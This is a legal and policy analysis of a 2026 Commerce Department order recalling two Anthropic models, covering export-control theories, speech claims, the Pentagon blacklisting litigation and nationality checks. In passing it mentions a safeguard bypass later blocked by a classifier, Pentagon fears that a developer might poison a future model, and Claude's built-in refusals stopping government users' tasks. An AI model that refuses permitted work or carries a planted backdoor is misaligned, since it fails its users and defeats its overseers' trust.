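
The core wording was already in a 2001 copy of the rules from the agency's predecessor, the Bureau of Export Administration. Officials could require a licence for "specified items to specified end-users" if they found an "unacceptable risk" that somebody would use the items in a weapons programme or divert them to one. They did not have to show that this had already happened. This test suits an emergency, but it leaves the exporter with little to dispute.

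Commerce has often used such letters for chips. HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, notes that Nvidia received some in 2025 about sales to China. Chip letters concern a physical product and a destination, while the June letter covered two online services and, apparently, every foreign national in the world. Just Security calls that breadth unprecedented and says access to these models had not been subject to any export restriction before.

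Just Security connects the power to send these letters with weapons of mass destruction. But Reuters reports that Lutnick cited the danger of foreign military intelligence, which seems closer to section 744.22 of the regulations. That section covers military-intelligence users in Burma, China, Russia, Venezuela and countries on two other lists, so it is a strange basis for barring civilians in countries such as Canada.

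The government's best answer is probably the risk of diversion. Anthropic could not tell who its users were, so an account in a Canadian's name might have belonged to a Chinese intelligence officer. The government could argue that only a ban on all foreigners would remove that risk. But an intelligence officer can pose as an American just as easily, so the same argument supports shutting out everyone whose identity Anthropic had not checked, including Americans, which would stretch a law about exports.

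Commerce can also reissue a letter after withdrawing it. When Lutnick lifted the June controls, he reserved the right to reimpose them "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for deciding whether either condition had been met.

### If the order controlled the weights

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have been controlling in June: the model's weights, the dangerous content the model can produce, and any access to the running model. He thinks export law applies most clearly to the weights, since sending the file abroad is an export in the ordinary sense.

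The Commerce Department had put some model weights on its control list through the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration released on January 13, 2025, a week before leaving office. The rule covered the weights of certain advanced closed models with both civilian and military uses, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025) describes these as the first export controls on model weights.

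The regulations also extended the licence requirement to weights that a company produced abroad using a data centre with American chips on the control list. Fine-tuning or compressing the model would not have exempted the new version.

Companies were supposed to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on May 15, 2025, but never had to. On May 13, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its staff not to enforce it (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). Rozenshtein dates the withdrawal to Trump's return to office, which is almost four months too early. Commerce also promised to publish a regulation formalizing the rescission, and took eighteen months to do so.

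In June 2026 the published regulations therefore still contained a licence requirement for advanced model weights that Commerce had promised not to enforce. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) still described a policy of non-enforcement on May 31, twelve days before the letter to Anthropic. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the entry for model weights, number 4E091, remained in the regulations until November 19, 2026.

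The administration had called the rule burdensome and ill-conceived, so relying on it would have been awkward. Still, the entry is useful evidence that weights count as technology, because the "E" in 4E091 marks that category. The deemed-export rule covers technology but not object code. Letting a foreign employee in San Francisco inspect weights is therefore an export if they are technology, but may not be if they are closer to a compiled program, which a machine runs and nobody reads. Removing the entry reopens the question of which they are, although Commerce could still send a letter about unlisted weights.

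The trouble with the weights reading is that it covers so few people. Users of a hosted model never receive the weights, so controlling the weights would not affect ordinary customers anywhere. Rozenshtein says it would affect Anthropic employees who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents. Some might be researchers needed to fix the problem, and a lasting control would make it harder for American laboratories to hire abroad. Even this may overstate its reach, because a foreign employee who only chats with the model has no more access to the weights than a customer does.

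An order limited to weights would also have affected cloud partners. For Amazon or Google to run a copy in Frankfurt, someone would have to send the weights to Germany. The regulations exempt some encrypted transfers and storage, but a server has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model. Such an order might therefore have stopped foreign hosting but left a customer in Frankfurt free to use a copy in Virginia, which is far less than the government obtained in June.

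### If the order controlled dangerous outputs

Alternatively, the export could be the model's answer. A model that explains how to break into a power company's network might supply information necessary for the development or use of hacking tools that the regulations control. Rozenshtein thinks the definition of "technology" arguably covers such outputs. Sending the answer to a user in Brazil would then be an ordinary export, and giving it to a Brazilian student in Boston would be a deemed export.

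This reading comes closest to what worried officials, but it covers only a small part of what a model writes, because most answers are not technology in the legal sense and published information is excluded. Anthropic said that the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it first reviewed were already known. If the public could read about them, describing them to a foreigner was probably not a controlled export. Working attack code for a previously unknown flaw would be much easier to bring within the rules.

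Whether an answer counts as technology also doesn't depend on which model produced it. If Fable 5's explanation of a flaw was an export, so were the explanations from the weaker models that reproduced Amazon's results. Commerce could send a letter only about the model it considered most dangerous, but it would need a reason beyond the outputs it had seen. This reading also would not stop an American criminal in Ohio from asking for the same attack code, because giving technology to a US citizen inside the country is not an export.

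An order based on outputs would most naturally require Anthropic to filter out certain answers to foreign persons, and the rest of the service could keep running. As Rozenshtein argues, Commerce could justify a ban on all foreign access only as a precaution, on the ground that Anthropic's safeguards were not good enough. The two sides disagreed about whether they were.

### If the order controlled all use

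Anthropic's description of the order best fits the broadest reading, under which every foreign national needs a licence to use the models, whatever they ask and wherever they are.

Greenberg Traurig warned that Anthropic's customers, too, might have to control API calls, autonomous agents and any internal system that sends prompts or code to a restricted model. An American bank, for example, could commit a deemed export if a foreign contractor used a coding tool that called Fable 5 in the background, perhaps without the contractor's knowledge.

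Export law fits the use of a hosted model least well. The weights do not move and most of the model's answers do not count as "technology", so the government would have to treat using an item as exporting it. But the general definition of an export does not mention use.

A government lawyer might try to apply two provisions of the regulations to the use of a hosted model. One concerns software keys, which let a customer run a program. Commerce controls a key in the same way as the software it unlocks, and if it later requires a licence for the software, new keys need one too. An API key is a little like a software key, but it only lets the customer send requests to a program on someone else's computer, whereas a software key ordinarily unlocks a program that the customer has. The other provision covers passwords and network access codes, but only where the person who transfers them knows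 that this will release technology or software without a required licence, and a password for a chat page doesn't release the model's weights.

The other provision, section 744.6, bars Americans from certain activities that support foreign weapons programmes and military-intelligence users. It is one of the nine provisions under which Commerce can send a letter, and because it concerns support, the government might not have to show that any item crossed a border. It could be a sound basis for ordering Anthropic to close an account belonging to a Chinese military-intelligence unit, but it is a poor basis for closing all other customers' accounts. Nothing public indicates that Commerce relied on either provision.

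### The dispute over remote access

Commerce's past practice weighs against the broadest reading of export law. Rozenshtein points out that export controls have not traditionally applied when foreigners use American software as a service. In a January 2009 advisory opinion on cloud computing, Commerce said that selling computing capacity over the internet was a service outside the regulations, because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology. A hosted model is a more powerful service than any offered in 2009, but the customer still doesn't receive the software.

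BIS notes in its regulations that its legal authority may extend further than they do, so Commerce might be able to rewrite the definition of an export to include remote use. It had not done so by June, and a letter sent under the existing regulations would still have to comply with them.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the bill's sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, told Congress that "physical export controls" under the current rules do not apply to remote access. The House voted for this power five months before the June order, although the broadest reading assumes Commerce already had it.

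This is good evidence of how lawmakers understood the law, but it does not settle what the law is. Congress sometimes passes a bill to remove doubt about existing law, and one chamber cannot change an earlier statute on its own. Lawler was also thinking mainly about Chinese companies that rent computing power, not about people who use a chatbot. The bill was not yet law in mid-November, when Tang still listed it as having passed the House and senators were pursuing their own proposals.

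Commerce then issued a rule on remote access. Chinese companies cannot buy the most advanced American chips, but some had been renting them in data centres in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the sender knows the data centre will supply significant computing power to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of combined chip power, which Commerce counts across linked data centres. The requirement can also apply after the chips have arrived, if the data centre begins to serve such customers.

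The licence applies to the chips. Commerce did not declare that renting a computer over the internet is an export, even though remote use was the problem it wanted to solve. It had taken a similar approach in January, when it made remote-access safeguards one of the conditions for easier review of some chip sales to China, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) explains. Commerce could have simply declared remote use an export if its lawyers had been confident that the law already treated it as one.

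There are other possible reasons for the choice. A licence tied to the chips gives Commerce power over foreign data-centre owners that it might otherwise lack, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies evading existing chip controls. Morrison Foerster reports that Commerce made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements, so officials may read their existing powers more broadly than outside lawyers do.

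The November rule would not have helped the government in June. It applies to chips that someone exports, or that someone moves or puts to a new use abroad, and a model on American servers uses chips that may never leave the country. A foreign user's access to Claude was therefore no more clearly an export after November 19 than on June 12. Commerce had meanwhile deleted its only listed control on weights.

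### Why published weights fall outside

Open-weight models fall outside the regulations for a different reason. Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software stops being subject to the regulations once it is available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination, and posting it on a public website is enough to meet that test.

The result is a little perverse. The government used a letter to stop Fable 5, which Anthropic could monitor and switch off. If Anthropic had posted the same weights on a public website for anyone to copy and pass on without restriction, the export regulations would not have covered them. The AI Diffusion Rule had the same gap, since it covered only closed models.

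Not every downloadable model clearly qualifies. Llama is open to dispute because Meta sets conditions on who may use it and for what. Meta could argue that these terms restrict use of the model, not its redistribution. The government could respond that a condition on who may use the model also restricts its dissemination. This dispute does not arise for a model released under a permissive licence.

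The exclusion gives a developer little protection before release. Weights on a private server are not yet public, so Commerce could require a licence before the developer sent them to a foreign partner. It is less clear whether Commerce could stop the developer from publishing them. The regulations expressly count making encryption software available for download abroad as an export, unless the provider takes adequate precautions. They have no equivalent provision for software in general, which suggests that publishing other material online is not normally an export that needs a licence.

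Commerce has made exceptions to the exclusion before. Some published encryption software is still subject to the regulations, and so are computer files that a machine can use to produce a firearm. Commerce could write a similar exception for dangerous model weights. This would give it a legal basis for acting against later exports of the weights, but it would also invite a free-speech challenge and would not remove copies already abroad.

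### The shield against ordinary review

The Administrative Procedure Act requires federal agencies to give notice and take public comments before they adopt most rules, and it usually lets companies sue to have arbitrary decisions set aside. Export controls are largely exempt from both provisions. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code excludes functions exercised under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, with two exceptions that concern penalties.

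Because of the exemption, Anthropic could not have argued under the Administrative Procedure Act that Lutnick gave no adequate reasons, or that Commerce had no good explanation for restricting Fable 5 but not GPT-5.5. Both arguments would ordinarily be available, but the exemption bars them however strong they are on the facts.

The Export Administration Act of 1979 had a similar exemption, and a volume from the National Academies Press noted that it was the only major export-control statute that shielded Commerce from this kind of review. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* shows that Congress paired the old exemption with a statement of intent that Commerce should, where practicable, publish new controls as proposals and give people a meaningful chance to comment. The corresponding section of the 2018 Act has no such statement.

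That section does require the president to notify two congressional committees, and give reasons, before amending the regulations, even to correct a definition. A letter to one company doesn't amend the regulations, so Commerce can apparently avoid this check too when it restricts a single model by letter.

A company can still bring constitutional claims, or argue that officials went beyond what Congress authorised. The second argument depends on how "export" is defined. The exemption protects functions exercised under the Act, and if remote use is not an export, a challenger could say that Commerce was not exercising such a function when it stopped foreigners from using a chatbot. The government would reply that the Act empowers Commerce to require licences, and that the exemption covers even a mistaken requirement. If a judge accepted that reply, the exemption would protect Commerce even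 where its authority was most doubtful. A company could try to get a ruling by ignoring a letter and waiting for the government to act, but it would risk criminal penalties, which according to Spencer Fane compelled Anthropic to comply.

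## What the Constitution and the courts allow

No court has ruled on whether a recall like the one in June violates the Constitution or exceeds Commerce's powers. The closest litigation is over the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, a separate dispute in which two federal courts ruled for opposite sides.

### Weights, code and answers as speech

The First Amendment bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech, so it can help a developer only if a model or its output counts as speech.

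American courts faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when exporting encryption software required a licence. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code and a paper describing it. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in his favour in 1999, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another. By then the licensing rules he challenged were part of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic 27 years later.

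The ruling is not binding, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case and the government then loosened its rules. A second appeals court reached a similar result in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a suit by a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should also consider what the code can do. In 2001 a third court used similar reasoning to uphold an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs.

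Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply these cases to AI. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms for training and running a model, since engineers write, read and argue about them. Weights are harder to defend as speech. Nobody discusses a model's trillions of parameters one by one, and Mark and Scher liken them to object code, which instructs a machine. The comparison is a good one, although they overstate the Ninth Circuit's ruling when they say it declined to protect object code. The panel expressed no opinion on the matter. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) raises the opposite possibility, that language models are in a sense built out of expression, including the written "constitution" on which Anthropic trains Claude, but takes no position on whether such a claim would succeed.

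Recalling a hosted model stops people from getting its answers, which have a stronger claim to protection. Mark and Scher doubt that courts will treat a model as a speaker with its own rights, but they expect courts to protect text that a person uses a model to produce, much as they protect other tools of expression. Readers have rights too. Mark and Scher cite the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who points out that the Supreme Court has protected even foreign propaganda and the words of the dead because the audience benefits. Peter Salib, another scholar they cite, argues that AI outputs are not protected speech.

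Judges have barely begun to choose between these views. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida considered a lawsuit against Character Technologies by the mother of a boy who had died by suicide after long exchanges with one of its chatbots. The judge would not hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive it.

A developer could win this argument and still lose its case. *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) concerned a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or shut it down in the United States. The Supreme Court assumed that the law burdened speech and upheld it anyway on national security grounds. But Congress had passed that law after years of public debate, while the June order was a letter from one cabinet secretary.

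### When a licence is a prior restraint

Courts are especially suspicious of a prior restraint, which stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Mark and Scher distinguish two kinds. A "classic" prior restraint bars the release of particular information, and the government can defend it only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They think a scheme for classifying AI research would have to meet that test. An "administrative" prior restraint is a licensing system with general rules. They put limits on open release and API access in this category. They argue that a requirement for approval before release would probably be upheld even if models or their outputs are protected speech, because the procedure itself gives developers enough protection.

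That depends on the procedure. The leading case, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court required three safeguards:

- the censor must decide within a short, fixed period;
- a court must be able to rule promptly;
- the censor must go to court to keep a film off the screen, and must prove its case there.

Later cases added that licensing officials need definite standards, since an official with open-ended discretion can punish a speaker without admitting it. A statute with published tests and firm deadlines could meet these requirements. The June letter met almost none of them. It ran "until further notice", the regulations' test of "unacceptable risk" leaves officials very wide discretion, and Commerce did not have to go to court. The Ninth Circuit panel had found much the same faults in the encryption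 rules in 1999. Under those rules, officials judged each application against national security and foreign policy interests, with no firm deadline for appeals and no judicial review.

The government's best reply would be that it was regulating Fable 5's capabilities, not the content of its output. A court that agreed would apply a less demanding test, asking whether the restriction served an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and burdened no more speech than reasonably necessary. Keeping hacking tools from foreign intelligence services is easily such an interest. The burden on speech is harder to justify, because the order cut off every foreign user over a bypass that Anthropic later blocked with a new classifier. But the classifier did not exist on June 12, and a court would probably allow a broader restriction until it did.

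Those who regard models as speech would answer that an evaluator cannot test a model for danger without examining its content. For example, testing whether a model will produce instructions for culturing a pathogen means examining its output on a particular subject. The Supreme Court held in 2002 that a permit system which ignores content, such as one for large gatherings in a park, does not need the full *Freedman* safeguards. If judges think a capability test is like a park permit, Mark and Scher are probably right that approval schemes can survive. If they think it is more like film censorship, Congress would have to write the safeguards into the law, and a gate that an agency created on its own would be very vulnerable to legal challenge.

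### Requests with a threat behind them

When a government only makes a request, there is no order for a court to strike down, but courts sometimes examine whether the request was coercive. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for the young. The commission had no power to ban anything, but it thanked the distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer usually visited afterwards to ask what they had done. The Supreme Court treated this as an unlawful system of censorship.

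The modern version of the rule comes from *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association claimed that Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had pressed insurers to drop it and had offered one of them leniency over unrelated violations. A unanimous Supreme Court let the case proceed. It held that officials may try to persuade, but may not convey a threat of adverse government action in order to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider the official's words and tone, whether the official has power over the listener, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

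The request to stagger GPT-5.6 has some of these features. The administration had just stopped two of Anthropic's models, so it plainly had power over OpenAI. Sam Altman called the limited launch "bad news", which suggests unwelcome pressure but does not show that he felt threatened. No one has published the request or reported that officials mentioned consequences. On the public evidence, a judge could reasonably rule either way on whether this was coercion.

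OpenAI would find it harder to show that the pressure was aimed at speech. In *Bantam Books* the state wanted to stop the sale of certain books, and in *Vullo* the regulator allegedly disliked a group's advocacy. But officials reportedly wanted GPT-5.6 delayed because of its hacking ability. The coercion cases do not cover such a delay, however hard officials pushed, unless releasing a model is itself expression. They would apply much more readily if officials asked a developer to change its model's answers about politics.

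### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the Northern District of California, describes the contract dispute behind the litigation between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. The terms for using Claude had always forbidden lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two.

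On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. In early March the government formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

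Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because challenges under one of the statutes must go to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26, but the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the designation before it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during an active conflict.

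Lin gave her final ruling on August 27, and Anthropic won nearly everything. For a retaliation claim, a plaintiff has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government then has to prove that it would have done the same thing anyway. Lin found the motive in the government's own papers. In the four-page memorandum behind the designation, an official wrote that Anthropic's risk had risen partly because it was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". A day after Hegseth signed the designation, the same official emailed Anthropic to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin also cited *Vullo* to reject the argument that a dispute over business terms cannot involve protected speech.

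The Pentagon first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the model is running on the Pentagon's systems, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before installing it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version, and conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

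Lin also ruled that the Pentagon had denied Anthropic due process, the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of fair procedure. The designation damaged the company's reputation and took away its right to compete for federal work, and no emergency justified imposing it without first hearing from the company. She held that the Pentagon had also misread the statute, skipped a required discussion of milder measures, and relied on a risk assessment from the wrong official. Under her ruling, the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

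Four weeks later, on September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had ample support for seeing a risk. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users, and a dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether it would work when needed. Katsas found no retaliation, because the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term and not for its views on AI regulation. He also found no due process violation, because the Pentagon had promptly given its reasons and let the company respond. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

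On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will take the case because it has reversed panels that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request had emerged by early December, so the September ruling stands.

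### Why the two courts could differ

The courts disagreed partly because they were applying different laws, as AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* noted of their spring rulings. Lin applied a 2010 statute that concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The D.C. Circuit applied a 2018 statute that concerns the risk that "any person" may do so or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. An openly restrictive supplier is much easier to describe as a person who might manipulate a product than as an adversary. The 2018 law also lets an agency act first and give notice afterwards in urgent national security cases.

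The two courts were also reviewing different acts. Lin reviewed the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, an order the government's lawyers admitted had no basis in statute. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. Judges give the government more freedom when it buys than when it regulates, but Lin refused to apply the more lenient standard for public contracts because the measures before her reached far beyond purchasing.

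But the statutes do not explain everything, because the two courts read the same events differently. Lin treated Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a commercial product fault that Anthropic had helped fix. She also noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon the company had no objection to the overseas operation. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". That is equally true of the rival models the Pentagon went on buying.

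### Retaliation and fair procedure in a recall

Courts should defer less to the government on a recall than they did to the Pentagon as a buyer, because a recall uses government power to control a company's dealings with everyone else. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the technology trade association CCIA worries about uncertainty for contractors. The court did not decide whether officials may take a model away from private customers.

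A retaliation claim over the June order would be weaker than the one Anthropic won in California. The timing is suggestive, since the letter came during the Pentagon lawsuits and two days after Amodei published his essay on AI policy. But nobody has produced evidence of motive like Hegseth's posts. Amazon's report gave officials a separate reason to act, and the government could argue that it would have sent the letter to any company whose safeguards had failed in that way. Its handling of GPT-5.6 would support that argument. Anthropic would want to know why GPT-5.5 stayed online, and internal messages obtained in a lawsuit might show why better than anything now public.

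To decide whether a procedure is fair, judges weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of error and the value of better procedures, and the government's interest. Lin drew on a ruling the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier in favour of Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. The government must warn the company, disclose its unclassified evidence and accept a written reply before acting, unless it shows a particular need for haste.

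A court might not be much troubled by the lack of a hearing on June 12, because a bypass that foreign spies might exploit within hours is a plausible reason for haste. The lack of specifics, which Anthropic complained about, is harder to defend. Even under the more lenient September ruling, the Pentagon won partly because it had promptly given its reasons. The daily meetings after June 12 would count in the government's favour if officials disclosed enough in them for Anthropic to respond.

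The government could also argue that Anthropic had lost nothing the Constitution protects. The Supreme Court held in 1904 that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. Mark and Scher consider the due process risk to an approval scheme negligible, but they advise lawmakers to define what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins. That advice implies a difference between gates and recalls, because a company whose model is already on sale has customers and contracts to lose, while one awaiting approval has not yet acquired anything.

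### Clear authorisation from Congress

An executive order cannot create a compulsory licence by itself. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. Executive Order 14409 makes its reviews voluntary, which avoids the problem.

An agency that relied on an old statute would face the major questions doctrine. Under that doctrine, which the Supreme Court set out in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency claiming a power of great economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. Mark and Scher conclude that a release-approval regime would therefore need new legislation. That seems right for any scheme covering the whole industry, because all the signs the Court has looked for are present: a new use of an old law, very large economic stakes,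 and a Congress that has been debating the same power without granting it.

It is less certain whether the major questions doctrine applies to the June order. The order covered two models for eighteen days, and Congress deliberately gave Commerce broad discretion over exports. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had never applied the doctrine to national security or foreign policy. In February 2026, though, the Court held that an emergency-powers law allowing the president to "regulate" imports did not allow him to impose tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, and the other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. A challenger could use either approach to argue that chatting with a hosted model is not an export.

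It is difficult to get a judge to decide that question. Because the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to these controls, a company would probably have to argue that Commerce had acted *ultra vires*, meaning wholly outside its powers. The Supreme Court said in 2025 that this route is open only when an agency goes entirely beyond its authority and violates a specific prohibition in a statute. A doubtful reading of "export" might not be enough. Even Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his powers, because the company had not shown that he clearly lacked constitutional authority for his directive.

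### Who could have sued, and why no court ruled

To bring a federal case, a plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Anthropic had standing in June, and its foreign employees in the United States, whom the order barred directly, very probably did too.

American customers also lost Fable 5, although the order did not name them. The government could argue that Anthropic caused this by choosing to switch the models off for everyone, but the Supreme Court has accepted that people can sue over the predictable effect of government action on somebody else's choices. American users could also cite a 2020 case in which WeChat users in California persuaded a judge, on free-speech grounds, to suspend a Commerce Department ban on the Chinese messaging app. Customers abroad would find it much harder to challenge the order, because the Supreme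 Court has held that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the Constitution.

Would-be GPT-5.6 customers left off OpenAI's first list would face a different problem in court. They would have to prove that officials, and not OpenAI, had kept them off. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court threw the case out because the users could not show that the pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused their particular losses. OpenAI could have sued more easily, but it accepted the arrangement.

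In Anthropic's case, eighteen days left little time for a ruling. In the Pentagon dispute, Lin suspended the government's measures seventeen days after the lawsuit was filed, which most judges would call fast. At that pace, a lawsuit filed on the first business day after the June letter would have produced a first ruling at about the time Fable 5 came back.

If officials stop doing something but might start again, a court can still rule on whether it was lawful. Lin relied on this principle in August. Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments, so Anthropic could have argued that the threat remained. But a company that has just got its best models back on those terms has good reason not to sue.

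## Can a provider cut off some users and keep the rest?

The June order required Anthropic to shut out foreign nationals, and Anthropic cut off all users within five hours. To block only foreign nationals from a hosted model, a provider would have to know every user's nationality. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, notes that Anthropic had no reliable way to check this "at commercial API scale", meaning across all the businesses whose software calls its models.

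### What a provider knows about its users

The provider of a hosted model usually has a user's email address, their payment method and the network address of each request. It can use these to guess which country the user is in and where they bank, but not their nationality. It can't distinguish a French engineer in Chicago with an American bank card from an American living there, and an American student in Lyon may look French. If Anthropic had blocked every foreign connection, it would have cut off the student but not the engineer.

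Business customers are harder to sort by nationality than consumers, because a bank's single account can cover thousands of employees, and a reseller's account can cover customers the provider never sees. Where a cloud partner runs the model, as Amazon does on Bedrock, the partner would have to check the users. A nationality gate would therefore require several companies to build matching checks, and a user refused by one platform could try another.

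Anthropic could have sorted its own staff most easily, because American employers have to record whether each new employee is a citizen, a permanent resident or another foreigner with permission to work. But shutting out staff has its own drawback. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) reported that Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, had predicted the order would lead many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to go home. The order ended too soon to test this prediction.

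Customers who screen their own employees also take a legal risk, since American law restricts discrimination by citizenship. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export-compliance checks had discriminated against non-citizen workers.

### What each check can establish

Providers have several ways to check who is using a model, and most of them were designed for some purpose other than establishing nationality.

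| Check | What it establishes | Cost in delay and privacy | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network location | The country a connection appears to come from | Almost none | People can route their traffic through another country, and many foreigners live in the United States. |
| Payment details | Where a bank or card company has its customer | Little, since the provider already has them | One person can pay for another, and an employer pays for all its staff. |
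| Identity document | Who a person is and, with a passport, one nationality they hold | Minutes for most users and days for disputed cases; the provider or a contractor handles sensitive documents | Some documents are forged or borrowed, and a genuine user can hand over the login afterwards. |
| Company ownership | Who controls a business customer | Days or weeks for a complicated group, but little personal data | Owners can hide behind other companies, and ownership does not reveal who the employees are. |
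| Vetted-partner list | That somebody has examined a particular organisation | Weeks, and a long wait for everyone else | An insider or contractor can share access. |

Only the identity document bears directly on nationality, and it may not be conclusive. States issue driving licences to many non-citizens, so an ordinary licence doesn't prove that its holder is American. A US passport does, but roughly half of Americans don't have a valid one. Someone with a foreign passport may also be a US citizen.

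Anthropic had already begun introducing identity checks when the order arrived. Gizmodo reported that a new clause in its privacy policy would require users to verify their age or identity "in certain circumstances" with a document such as a driving licence or passport. Some people objected that they would soon have to identify themselves to a technology company before using an online service. Gizmodo thought the checks were unlikely to bring Fable 5 back. That seems right, because a check that accepts a driving licence may establish someone's age but cannot enforce a ban on foreign nationals.

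A universal check would also be more intrusive than an occasional one. People tell chatbots about their health, work and marriages, and it would let someone link those conversations to a legal name. A collection of millions of passport images would also attract thieves.

In mid-June some reports suggested that Fable 5 had returned with nationality checks. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a website that had repeated them, withdrew the story on June 22 because it could not substantiate it. Commerce lifted the controls before Fable 5 returned, so Anthropic never had to work out which users it could serve.

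### One error in a hundred

Even a fairly good check would have left Anthropic exposed. Suppose that a service has a million users, that a third of them are foreign nationals, and that its check wrongly passes one foreign national in a hundred. The number who get through is:

1,000,000 × 1/3 × 1/100 ≈ 3,333

If the check also wrongly refuses 3% of Americans, it locks out 20,000 people whom the order doesn't cover. Anthropic has said its recalled model was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. At 300 million users, the same rates would let a million foreign nationals through.

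Someone who gets past one check is more likely than average to get past a second, because a person who borrows an American's identity will often borrow the payment card and address too. If the two checks failed independently and each passed one foreign national in a hundred, about 33 in the original example would get past both, so the real number would be higher than that. The people the government worries about most, such as foreign intelligence officers, are also more likely to make the effort to get past both.

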